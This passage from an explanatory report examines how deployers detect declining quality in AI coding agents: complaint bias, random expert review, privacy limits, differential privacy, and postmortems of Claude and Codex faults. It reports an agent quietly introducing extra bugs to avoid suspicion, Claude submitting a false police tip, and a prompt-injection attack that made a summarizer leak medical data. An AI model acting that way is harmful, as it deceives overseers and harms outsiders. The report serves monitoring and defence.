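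A coding agent that introduces ordinary bugs slightly more often could escape suspicion in the same way, because every project has bugs. A deployer would be more likely to notice the increase by measuring outcomes in all sessions, such as how often later tests fail or developers revert the agent's changes.

### People without a feedback button

Some of the people affected by an agent never use it. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's evaluations and internal use. In one case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

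No customer was there to press thumbs-down, and the site marked the tip as spam. Even a careful reader would have had no obvious reason to contact Anthropic. The same problem arises when an agent sends a misleading email or submits bad code to someone else's project. The person instructing the agent may be happy with the session, while the person who has to deal with the result doesn't know that an agent was responsible.

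Deployers can make complaints from outsiders possible by having agents identify themselves and provide a contact address. Deployers can also search their logs for actions that affect outsiders, such as form submissions. This search doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem.

### Correcting for reporter bias

A deployer can survey a random sample of users at random times during their sessions instead of waiting for volunteers. A survey that appears only after a task is finished misses everyone who gave up. But people still choose whether to answer. Suppose 10% of users are dissatisfied, and 20% of them respond, compared with 9% of other users. Dissatisfied users then make up about 20% of the responses, twice their true share.

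That error doesn't distort a trend as long as it stays constant. But if a news story raises the response rate among dissatisfied users from 20% to 30%, their share of the responses rises from 20% to 27% even though no more users are dissatisfied. The overall response rate rises only from 10.1% to 11.1%, so a deployer could easily miss the cause. Random surveys also miss failures that users haven't noticed.

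The fixed weights that correct for a changing mix of tasks can also correct for a changing mix of users. In the example where highly fluent users doubled their share of conversations, the weighted rate of visible failures stays at 6.4 per 100. The deployer should define the groups by something that complaints don't affect, such as account age or subscription type.

Weighting complaints by user group can't recover failures that a group never reveals. Among the least fluent users, 24 of every 100 conversations had failures, but only about three had clearly visible ones. Giving these users' complaints more weight helps represent them fairly, but the failures in the other 21 or so conversations remain hidden. Weighting also fails if the mix of people reporting within a group changes, for example because a forum post reaches only its most frustrated members.

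Another remedy is to compare complaints about the updated agent with complaints about a similar product that hasn't changed. If complaints about the agent double while complaints about the other product rise by half, a general rise in complaining leaves an increase of one-third unexplained (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). But publicity usually focuses on the updated product, so it could still explain that increase. A group of users kept on the old version makes a better comparison, provided users don't know which version they have.

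Finding a comparison can also be hard. During the Eltroxin scare, the New Zealand center asked 83 other national centers about their experience. According to Medsafe's analysis, three replied, and two of those were in countries that didn't sell the brand.

The most direct remedy is to have experts review random sessions, including ones without complaints. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 sessions a week and 2,000 of them draw a complaint. Reviewers check 200 of those 2,000 and confirm a failure in 160, which implies about 1,600 failures among the sessions with complaints. They also check 500 sessions without complaints and find failures in 25, or 5%, which implies about 4,900 more among the other 98,000. Users are therefore complaining about roughly a quarter of the failures.

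Repeating the review shows whether the reporting rate has changed. If complaints double the next month and reviewers confirm the same share of them, but still find failures in 5% of the sessions without complaints, users are probably reporting a larger share of failures. If the failure rate in those sessions has doubled too, the agent is probably failing more often, or its tasks have become harder.

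The main problem is the number of sessions people have to read. With 500 reviews, the estimate of 4,900 hidden failures has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3,000 to 6,800. An increase from 5% to 7.5% would be only 1.6 standard errors, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. With 2,000 reviews in each month, the same increase would be about 3.3 standard errors. Language models can do a first pass, but people have to check a sample of the sessions the models clear as well as the ones they flag.

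Experts can find faults that both users and automated tests miss. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software issues (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but people reviewed some of its work and found none of it ready to use without changes. That model is now old, and a user who wants a quick prototype may not need such polished code. Reviewers should therefore judge a session by what the user asked for and record cosmetic flaws separately from failures that would change the user's mind about the result.

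## What privacy rules let a deployer see

Having experts review random sessions would correct for much of the reporter bias, but privacy rules often stop a deployer from reading those sessions. Agents handle source code, passwords and customer records, and some companies will use an agent only if the deployer keeps none of that data. An engineer's access to session data depends on the user's account type and on whether the user sent feedback.

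### Ordinary sessions and accounts with no retention

Anthropic keeps Claude Code sessions from Free, Pro and Max users for five years if they let the company use their data to improve its models, and for 30 days if they don't. It keeps business customers' sessions for 30 days by default. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and these logs may contain prompts and responses.

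Some business customers arrange for zero data retention, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines as not storing their prompts or responses once the company has answered the request. OpenAI leaves these customers' content out of its abuse logs, though some API features, such as file storage, still save data.

Both companies make exceptions for safety. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero retention, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that no employee can read this data by default. A few approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log records each time they do. An engineer investigating why code edits got worse probably couldn't use this data,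 because Anthropic keeps it for safety work.

Deployers can still count some actions without seeing any content. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists the anonymous metrics that Codex sends by default, including how often users undo its work and whether they approve or deny its requests. Each metric includes the model and the Codex version but not the command or the code. If a new version doubled the number of undos, OpenAI could see the increase but would need other evidence to explain it.

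### What a thumbs-down or feedback command sends

A user who sends feedback usually gives the deployer much more.

| Feedback | What the company receives | Stated time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating in Claude's business products | The whole conversation | Up to 5 years |
| Claude Code session survey | The rating alone | None stated |
| Transcript that a user agrees to share after the survey | The conversation, any sub-agents' transcripts and the raw session log | Up to 6 months |
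| Claude Code `/feedback` | The whole conversation, including code | 5 years |
| Thumbs rating in ChatGPT | The rating, and permission to train on the whole conversation | None stated |
| Thumbs-down in OpenAI's Playground | The conversation so far, including uploaded files, if the user agrees | None stated |
| Codex `/feedback` | A category, an optional note and, if the user agrees, recent session logs | None stated |

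The Codex entry comes from *Codex Telemetry*, which gives a log limit of about 4 MiB. A long session may exceed this limit, and the report would then lack the start of the session, where the user gave the original instructions.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't name the teams that can read feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs before using a thumbs rating for analysis, research or training. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* lists similar uses for the data that API customers share. In 2025, Google's privacy notice for its Gemini apps gave more detail about human review, saying that reviewers could read some chats and related feedback and that Google kept the reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account.

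These terms can affect how many people send feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on a conversation that a user rates, even if they have opted out of training. In August 2025, Anthropic promised to keep Claude Code feedback for only 30 days and not to train generative models on it. By September, the retention period in Anthropic's *Data policies* was five years. Engineers can now go back to much older reports, but cautious users may send fewer.

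Customers with zero-retention accounts share the least data. They can't turn on OpenAI's API feedback, and Claude Code never asks their users to share a transcript. If a fault mostly affects banks with these accounts, Anthropic might see the banks' survey scores fall but have no conversations to examine.

### Cases without controls

Privacy rules often let engineers read the sessions that users complain about but not similar sessions that went well, so the engineers have no control group to compare the complaints against.

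Suppose engineers read 100 reports of an agent editing the wrong files, and 60 come from projects with a very long instruction file. They can't tell from the reports alone whether the long file is a likely enough cause to investigate, because they also need to know how common such files are in ordinary sessions. If only 20% of ordinary sessions have one, the odds of finding one are six times as high among the reports (60/40 against 20/80), and the file is worth investigating. If 60% have one, the reports give no reason to suspect it.

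Anthropic had this problem in 2025, when its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported (quoted in Willison, 2025). The problem is smaller for properties that the deployer records for every session, such as the software version or server, because it can compare those without reading any conversations.

Privacy rules also make it harder to compare sessions over time. Anthropic doesn't combine a thumbs rating with the user's other conversations, so an engineer can't use the rating to find that user's last good session. Ordinary business sessions are deleted after 30 days, while reported ones can be kept for years. If someone suspects in June that an agent has been getting worse since January, the remaining January sessions will mostly be those with feedback or from users who agreed to long storage.

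As partial substitutes, engineers can still rerun a reported request on the old and new versions, or read conversations that users rated thumbs-up, though users who leave ratings differ from those who don't. They could get a better control group by inviting randomly chosen users to share all their sessions for a month, including uneventful ones, although some would refuse.

Customers can also investigate themselves. Claude Code saves transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days by default. A bank could run a script over those files and tell Anthropic how many sessions contained the problem, without sending any code.

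### Secrets and other people's data

An agent's log can reveal more than a chat log because the agent reads files and runs commands. A developer who reports a failed database update may also send a password from a settings file and the names of the company's customers.

When a Claude Code user shares a transcript after the survey, the software removes text that matches known patterns for API keys and access tokens. It uploads source code, file contents and the rest of the conversation unchanged. The patterns can catch a key that begins with a recognizable prefix, but they would probably miss a password like `bluebird7` and are not designed to match a customer's address.

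Deployers can also keep secrets from reaching the agent. Codex can withhold environment variables, which programs use to store settings, if their names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. This filter would withhold `PAYMENT_KEY` but not `DATABASE_URL`, which often includes a password.

A user who sends a log with a bug report can't consent on behalf of the customers whose records are in it. OpenAI requires organizations that share API data to confirm that they have the necessary permissions, and asks them to leave out sensitive or confidential information. But few developers are likely to check a long log line by line before reporting a bug.

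Removing more data from feedback protects more people, but it can also remove the evidence needed to investigate a complaint. Anthropic's thumbs feedback excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless it was copied into the conversation. If Claude misreads a Drive document, the engineer receives the wrong answer but may not have the document to check it against.

### Showing only totals

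A deployer can also have a model read the sessions and show people only the totals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described Anthropic's system for doing this:

1. **Summarize.** A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. **Cluster.** Software converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones together.
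3. **Drop small groups.** The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Describe.** A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another removes any group whose description still contains private information.
5. **Show totals.** Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group but not the conversations.

In a test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats in the right broad category. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a deployer could afford to repeat the analysis before and after every major release.

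Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes one such study, in which METR examined about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from before and after a model release. The sample included only consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, so the study could have missed a change that affected only business customers.

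Drift is hard to measure this way. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups. A group called "users frustrated by unwanted edits" could grow from one month to the next only because the software drew the boundaries differently. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the groups to understand what each category contains.

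A deployer could, for example, have a model check whether the agent edited files without permission in each session and answer "yes," "no" or "can't tell." The model needs the last two options because if it has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one. Badly worded questions are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations to check the answers. Anthropic had its partners test their questions on public chats first, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations.

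Minimum group sizes also hide rare faults. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations from a Google study of Gemini. With that minimum and a sample of 250,000 sessions, a fault that affected one session in 10,000 would produce only 25 cases, so the group would be dropped. Anthropic merges some small groups, so the cases might instead be placed in a group whose description doesn't mention the fault. A minimum number of accounts per group would also hide a fault that ruined 1,000 sessions at a single customer.

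Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, even when the consequences are serious. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and lets a few authorized employees trace results to individual accounts. A deployer could do the same for severe product faults, such as deleted files, but would lose much of the privacy protection.

Privacy protection can fail even when each group of chats must reach a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted similar chats so that Clio would group them with the target's. If the minimum is 50, 49 planted chats are enough to reach it with the target's chat. The planted chats also contained hidden instructions telling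 the summarizing model to reveal the details. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases with almost no wrong answers, and the model that checks for private information missed major leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because it doesn't publish a study's sampling dates until afterwards. Privacy experts at Imperial College London also tried and failed to identify anyone from Anthropic's published results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit didn't rule out their attack. The risk is probably lower for an internal quality report, because an outsider would also need access to the results.

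### What differential privacy costs

Exact totals can reveal information about one person even without a summary. If a slice has 212 thumbs-downs with a certain user's data and 211 without it, that user gave one. Differential privacy prevents such deductions by adding random noise. For any possible result:

**P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)**

The same limit applies in the other direction. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding one person's data can make a result at most 10.5% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make the result up to 2.7 times as likely.

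In the earlier example, a fault raised the daily thumbs-downs in a slice of 20,000 sessions from about 100 to 212. If each session belongs to a different person, nobody can change the count by more than one.

With the central method, the deployer collects the true ratings and adds noise only to the total it shows. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution centered on zero. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1, so the increase of 112 is still easy to see.

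With randomized response, each user's device adds the noise before it sends anything, so even the deployer can't be sure what a user answered. The device tells the truth with this probability:

**P(true answer) = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)**

At ε = 1, a device sends the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. On a normal day, the deployer receives about 5,425 thumbs-downs, nearly all of them false. The fault raises the total by about 52, to 5,477, but chance alone typically moves it by 63. The deployer can estimate the true count because it knows how often devices reverse the answer, but this correction also increases the typical error to about 136.

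| Method | Standard deviation of the added noise | Increase of 112, compared with all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 0 | 10 SD |
| Laplace noise on the total, ε = 0.1 | 14 | 6 SD |
| Randomized response on each device, ε = 1 | 136 | 0.8 SD |

Randomized response hides the fault even though its ε is ten times as large, giving a weaker mathematical privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, its error would be about 1,400. But users don't have to trust the deployer with their true ratings.

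The central method also needs more noise if one person can affect many counts. A developer who rates 40 sessions can change the total by 40, so protecting all of that person's ratings requires 40 times as much noise, which would hide the fault unless the deployer counts each user only once. Overlapping slices are harder to handle. If every session is counted by version, region and operating system, keeping the combined ε at 0.1 triples the noise in each count, and the increase falls to about 2.6 standard deviations, below the usual limit of three. Privacy loss also adds up across daily reports for someone who uses the agent every day.

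Under differential privacy, finding an unexpected problem is much harder than counting a known one. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system, built at Google, that is similar to Clio. It groups conversations with a private method, selects common keywords using noisy counts, and gives only the keywords to the model that writes the summaries. As the researchers tightened the privacy settings, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that matched those from a version without formal privacy fell from 72% to 8%. A strict setting could therefore remove the unfamiliar complaints that a deployer wants to discover.

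Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations without reading any of the prompts, with a total ε of at most 0.04. They could describe broad uses of image generation, but because of the noise added for privacy, they could not precisely compare the language in people's prompts. The privacy guarantee protects each conversation separately, so someone with many conversations has weaker protection overall.

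### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, which agent logs often contain. A company needs a legal basis for using this information, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's interests. It must collect data for specific purposes, use no more than it needs and delete the data once that need ends. A deployer that stores conversations to catch abuse can't automatically reuse them to study coding quality. When a deployer handles personal data on a business customer's behalf, it generally has to follow the customer's instructions.

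The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data, so deployers have a reason to prefer totals to individual records. Anthropic checks its published results against three criteria in draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The criteria are that nobody can single out a person in the data, link the data to other information about that person, or infer something specific about them. Removing names from a log rarely meets these criteria, because the project and file paths may still identify the developer.

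By contrast, Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers are the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name. They must also keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. That is much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic and OpenAI commonly keep business data. An ordinary coding agent usually isn't high-risk, but it could become part of a system that is.

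Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 72, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, but most behavioral drift would not count as a serious incident.

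A deployer can sometimes meet these duties without anyone reading conversations. Software can check each session for known failures, record daily totals by version and task, and then delete the text on schedule. If the totals are anonymous, the deployer can keep them for years. But it has to choose what to measure before the text is deleted, because it can't go back later to count a symptom nobody had thought of.

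## How Anthropic and OpenAI traced complaints to causes

Anthropic has published postmortems of two waves of complaints about Claude, one from late summer 2025 and one from spring 2026. In the time between the two, OpenAI published an investigation of complaints about Codex. In each case, users complained before the company had its own evidence of a problem. The accounts also date most of the changes and fixes, which shows where the delays occurred.

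### Claude's server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own services, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this system that overlapped in August and September.

The earliest bug began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up those servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Some users reported worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

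That doubt was reasonable. For the hypothetical deployer with a million sessions and 5,000 thumbs-downs a day, a fault that affects 0.8% of sessions and makes a thumbs-down ten times as likely in them would add 360 thumbs-downs a day. If the underlying rate varies by 5% from day to day, that increase is only 1.4 standard deviations of the daily count.

Anthropic then introduced two more faults. On August 25, it put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers that caused Claude to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions or make obvious syntax errors in code. On August 26, new code for choosing the next token exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

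A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks at random from the likeliest ones. The compiler bug affected the approximate method that Anthropic's TPU servers used to find those tokens quickly. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the method returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the likeliest token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed the bug in the approximate method, which the workaround had masked.

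This bug was very hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran just before or after, or on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so if an engineer tried a user's example and got a good answer, that was only weak evidence against the complaint.

On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Negative reports jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. By then the problem was large enough to show up in user feedback. A fault affecting 16% of the invented deployer's sessions for a whole day would add 7,200 thumbs-downs, more than doubling the total.

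About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Requests through other companies' clouds were misrouted much less often, with the share peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends so many. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. The bad answers instead came in runs because the routing was "sticky," meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One developer could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague with the same task noticed nothing wrong, and their conflicting forum posts would both be accurate.

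In late August, user reports had become frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to start investigating. Its evaluations had missed the decline, and it later admitted to relying too heavily on noisy ones. The company has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the live system. These would have helped at the end of August but probably not at the start, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. If each test question sends one request, the score would have dropped by only 0.8 points even if every misrouting had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

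Anthropic rolled back the faulty TPU configuration on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4. It first observed the compiler bug in a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and rolled back the new code there on September 4. It later found that user reports about Claude Opus 3 matched the same bug, and rolled back the code for that model on September 12. Engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too as a precaution, which left open whether the bug had ever affected that model.

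Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, shows that the company's account was still incomplete on September 9. That day, Anthropic listed two resolved faults and wrote that it was still watching for problems, including reports about Claude Opus 4.1. Eight days later, its postmortem described a third fault, the stray characters, which had affected Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28. In the log, Anthropic also thanked users for "detailed community reports" that helped isolate the bugs.

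By Anthropic's count, the routing error lasted 30 days, from August 5 until the fix on September 4. The investigation began roughly three weeks in. Some customers waited longer for the fix because its rollout to Bedrock was not complete until September 18.

### OpenAI's search for a cause in Codex

Complaints about Codex increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for it. Neither the team's own use nor its overall product metrics showed a problem. Tibo says the team still considered the reports poorly understood and worth the full-time attention of some of its best engineers.

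The top-line metrics were weak evidence against the complaints. The bug that made Codex switch languages affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so even if all of those sessions had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points.

OpenAI announced its plan on October 24 and released the redesigned `/feedback` command, which tied each report to specific hardware, the next day.

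The team also asked for more reports to help it spot anomalies on any cluster or type of hardware. If 100 reports a day come from 50 equally busy clusters, each cluster averages two. A fault that doubles one cluster's reports to four won't stand out, because about one healthy cluster in seven gets four or more by chance. With 1,000 reports a day, each cluster averages 20, and a jump to 40 is more than four standard deviations above that average. A team that can't get more reports can add up several days' worth, as long as the fault lasts that long.

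To simplify the system, OpenAI then moved all employees to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of code on or off for some users. Sixty switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, which is too many for any team to test. Two users who report different behavior may also have different combinations.

From Monday, October 27, to Friday, a small group worked only on proposing possible causes and checking them one by one. It either rejected each proposed cause or fixed the problem it found.

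| Possible cause | How the team checked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Evaluations on each type of hardware and a model of user retention | Slightly worse performance on some older machines, which it removed |
| Compaction | Evaluations with different numbers of compactions | Worse performance after each one |
| New versions of the command-line tool | Evaluations of every version from 0.40 on | No regression |
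| Edits to the prompt | Evaluations of two months of changes | No regression |
| Web search | Evaluations with the feature turned on | No regression |
| The software between Codex and the model | A second review of over 100 code changes, and a comparison of the exact tokens sent | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |
| Slow servers | Analysis of response times | An avoidable delay of up to 50 milliseconds on some requests |

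The most unusual of these checks was a model of user retention. The team trained it to relate hourly retention (whether people kept using Codex) to properties of their requests, including the AI model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. It can use evidence from people who leave without complaining, but it only finds associations. If one cluster served mostly first-time users, for example, they might leave more often even if the machines worked perfectly. For the older hardware, the retention data gave some support to the evaluation results.

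The language bug was easier to connect to a complaint because its symptom was distinctive. In one published example, Codex explains in English where a program uses a certain function, then continues in Korean. OpenAI was using constrained sampling, which limits the model's choice of next token so that its output follows a required format. A bug in the sampling code produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data.

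On October 31, the team reported that it had found no single large cause. It attributed the complaints to small faults combined with gradual shifts in how people used Codex, such as more sessions with compaction and more connected tools. This conclusion was plausible but hard to confirm, because a week of full-time searching would probably turn up bugs in any system this complicated, whether or not users had complained. A bug can be linked to a complaint only if the symptom matches, as it did when Codex switched languages, or if complaints fall after the fix.

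Tibo gives no complaint counts from before and after the fixes. OpenAI changed the feedback command, the hardware, the compaction method and dozens of flags within days of each other, which was sensible for a company trying to help its users quickly. But even if complaints fell in November, it would be nearly impossible to know which change helped.

### The slowdown that a user traced

The October investigation also missed a serious bug. Version 0.43.0 of Codex's command-line tool, released on October 1, added a security step that ran as soon as the program started. OpenAI's *codex-process-hardening* (2025) describes the step, which removed, among other things, environment variables that an attacker could use to load malicious code.

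Some developers need those variables. One of them, `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`, sets where Linux programs look for shared libraries (collections of ready-made code). Codex stopped passing it to the programs it started. Many kept running but used slower libraries, or did calculations on the main processor that should have run on a graphics chip.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes tracking down the bug as a user. In one matrix multiplication test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the bug, about 11 times the 0.239 seconds it took without it. Fitch estimates that the bug made some work meant for graphics chips 100 to 300 times slower.

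Most users never encountered the bug because they keep their libraries in standard locations. Those who did got no warning. The security step ran before most of Codex's logging had started, and according to a comment in the code, debug builds, which engineers use to look for faults, skipped this step. In December 2025, an OpenAI engineer fixed how the same code handled unusual characters but left the removal of the variables in place.

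On January 8, 2026, Fitch opened issue 8945 on GitHub with the cause, a small test that reproduced the bug, and measurements. OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the bug had shipped. According to the note with the fix, OpenAI had added the security step as a precaution, not in response to a known threat. The note also cites a lower-numbered issue, 8472, so Fitch was probably not the first to report the missing variables. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI acknowledged "10x+ performance regressions" and thanked Fitch for the investigation.

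Fitch also infers a link between the bug and earlier complaints that Codex felt slow. OpenAI confirmed the bug and the slowdown in its notes but didn't connect them with the complaints of fall 2025. The bug also can't have been the original cause, because complaints were already increasing around September 15, two weeks before the affected version came out.

It could still explain some of the October complaints. Tibo's team had noticed Codex retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, as one would expect if a command that used to take three seconds now took half a minute. But a persistent model would do the same with any slow command, and the team's examples may have been unrelated to libraries.

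The October checks would probably have missed the bug even if it caused complaints. The evaluations covered versions from before and after October 1 and found no regression, as expected if the test machines kept their libraries in the usual places. The analysis of response times covered OpenAI's servers, but the slow calculations ran on users' computers.

Unlike most people who complain, Fitch could measure the slowdown locally and, because the code of Codex's command-line tool is public, find the change that had caused it. A Claude user in August 2025 could have described the stray Thai characters just as carefully but had no way to inspect Anthropic's servers.

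### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 had three separate causes in the harness. Anthropic reversed or fixed them after 34, 15 and 4 days, and the reasons for the delays differed.

The longest-lasting change, the lower default reasoning effort, was deliberate. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on March 4 and explained the change in a dialog box.

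Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the effort setting more visible with startup notices and an on-screen selector, then restored high effort on April 7 after more customers objected. Most of the 34 days therefore went into deciding what to do about a known cause. Anthropic both lowered and restored the effort level in response to feedback, and a team that looked only at the most recent complaints could easily keep changing the setting back and forth as users complained that the agent was too slow or not smart enough.

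The bug that deleted the agent's reasoning was much harder to diagnose. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so the model has a record of why it made each edit. To save time and money, Anthropic stores recently processed text in a cache, but removes it after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for an hour, the system would have to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic decided to shorten that one request by dropping the old reasoning.

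Because of the bug, each later request included only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the bug also removed the reasoning for the current step. The agent kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do. This loss also explained complaints about odd tool choices.

Because the conversation changed on every request, the system could no longer reuse the cached text. Anthropic believes this is why other users complained about reaching their usage limits too quickly. A deployer that grouped complaints only by symptom would have separated "Claude is forgetful" from "my limit ran out by noon" and probably sent them to different teams.

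Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers. One ran only inside the company and affected how messages waited in a queue. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testing the public version didn't reveal it either. The code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and the fix came out on April 10.

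The one-hour wait must have made the problem harder to reproduce too, because an engineer who pastes a user's prompt into a new session will see the agent behave normally. A report that the agent became forgetful after the user returned from a break would be far more useful than a report that it was forgetful.

The remaining problem was the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic had tested the limit for several weeks without finding a regression, and released it with Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect (called ablation), and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

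A drop that small is difficult to measure. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks and the agent passes 70% of them. If engineers run it once with each prompt, the two scores will typically differ by about three points by chance alone. For an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop, they would need about 3,700 independent attempts with each prompt. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks it used or how many evaluations showed no drop. If it ran dozens of evaluations, one could show a 3% drop by chance, though finding the drop in both models makes that less likely.

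InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the symptoms depended on when people used Claude Code and which features they used.

| Period in 2026 | Active problems |
|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Lower default effort |
| March 26–April 6 | Lower default effort and lost reasoning |
| April 7–9 | Lost reasoning |
| April 10–15 | None of the three, for users who had installed the update |
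| April 16–19 | Length limit |

Someone who complained on April 12 might have been running an old version, describing last week's experience, or reporting something else. Anthropic had started looking into reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation. It quickly established that its API and the servers behind it were unaffected. That ruled out the kind of fault it had found the previous year and suggested that the problem was in the harness.

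Anthropic says that users who sent `/feedback` reports or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" made it possible to find and fix the problems. It doesn't say how many such reports there were or which ones helped solve which problem.

After finding the lost-reasoning bug, Anthropic tested whether its AI code reviewer could have caught it. Opus 4.7 found the bug in the original code change when it had access to all the relevant projects, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change to examine. In daily use, the reviewer would also check many harmless changes, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it raises false alarms.

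### How long the faults lasted

The table counts the days from the release of each change to its first fix.

| Fault | Released | Fixed | Days | What made it hard to trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 | Few requests affected at first, then contradictory reports |
| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 | Other faults at the same time |
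| Claude: compiler bug | August 26, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 | Came and went for unrelated reasons |
| Codex: switching languages | Not published | Early November 2025 (planned) | Unknown | Fewer than one session in 400 |
| Codex: missing variables | October 1, 2025 | January 9, 2026 | 100 | Silent, and only on some users' computers |
| Claude Code: lower effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 | Cause known, but the company hesitated to reverse it |
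| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 | Needed an idle session, and other experiments masked it |
| Claude Code: length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 | Small effect that the usual evaluations missed |

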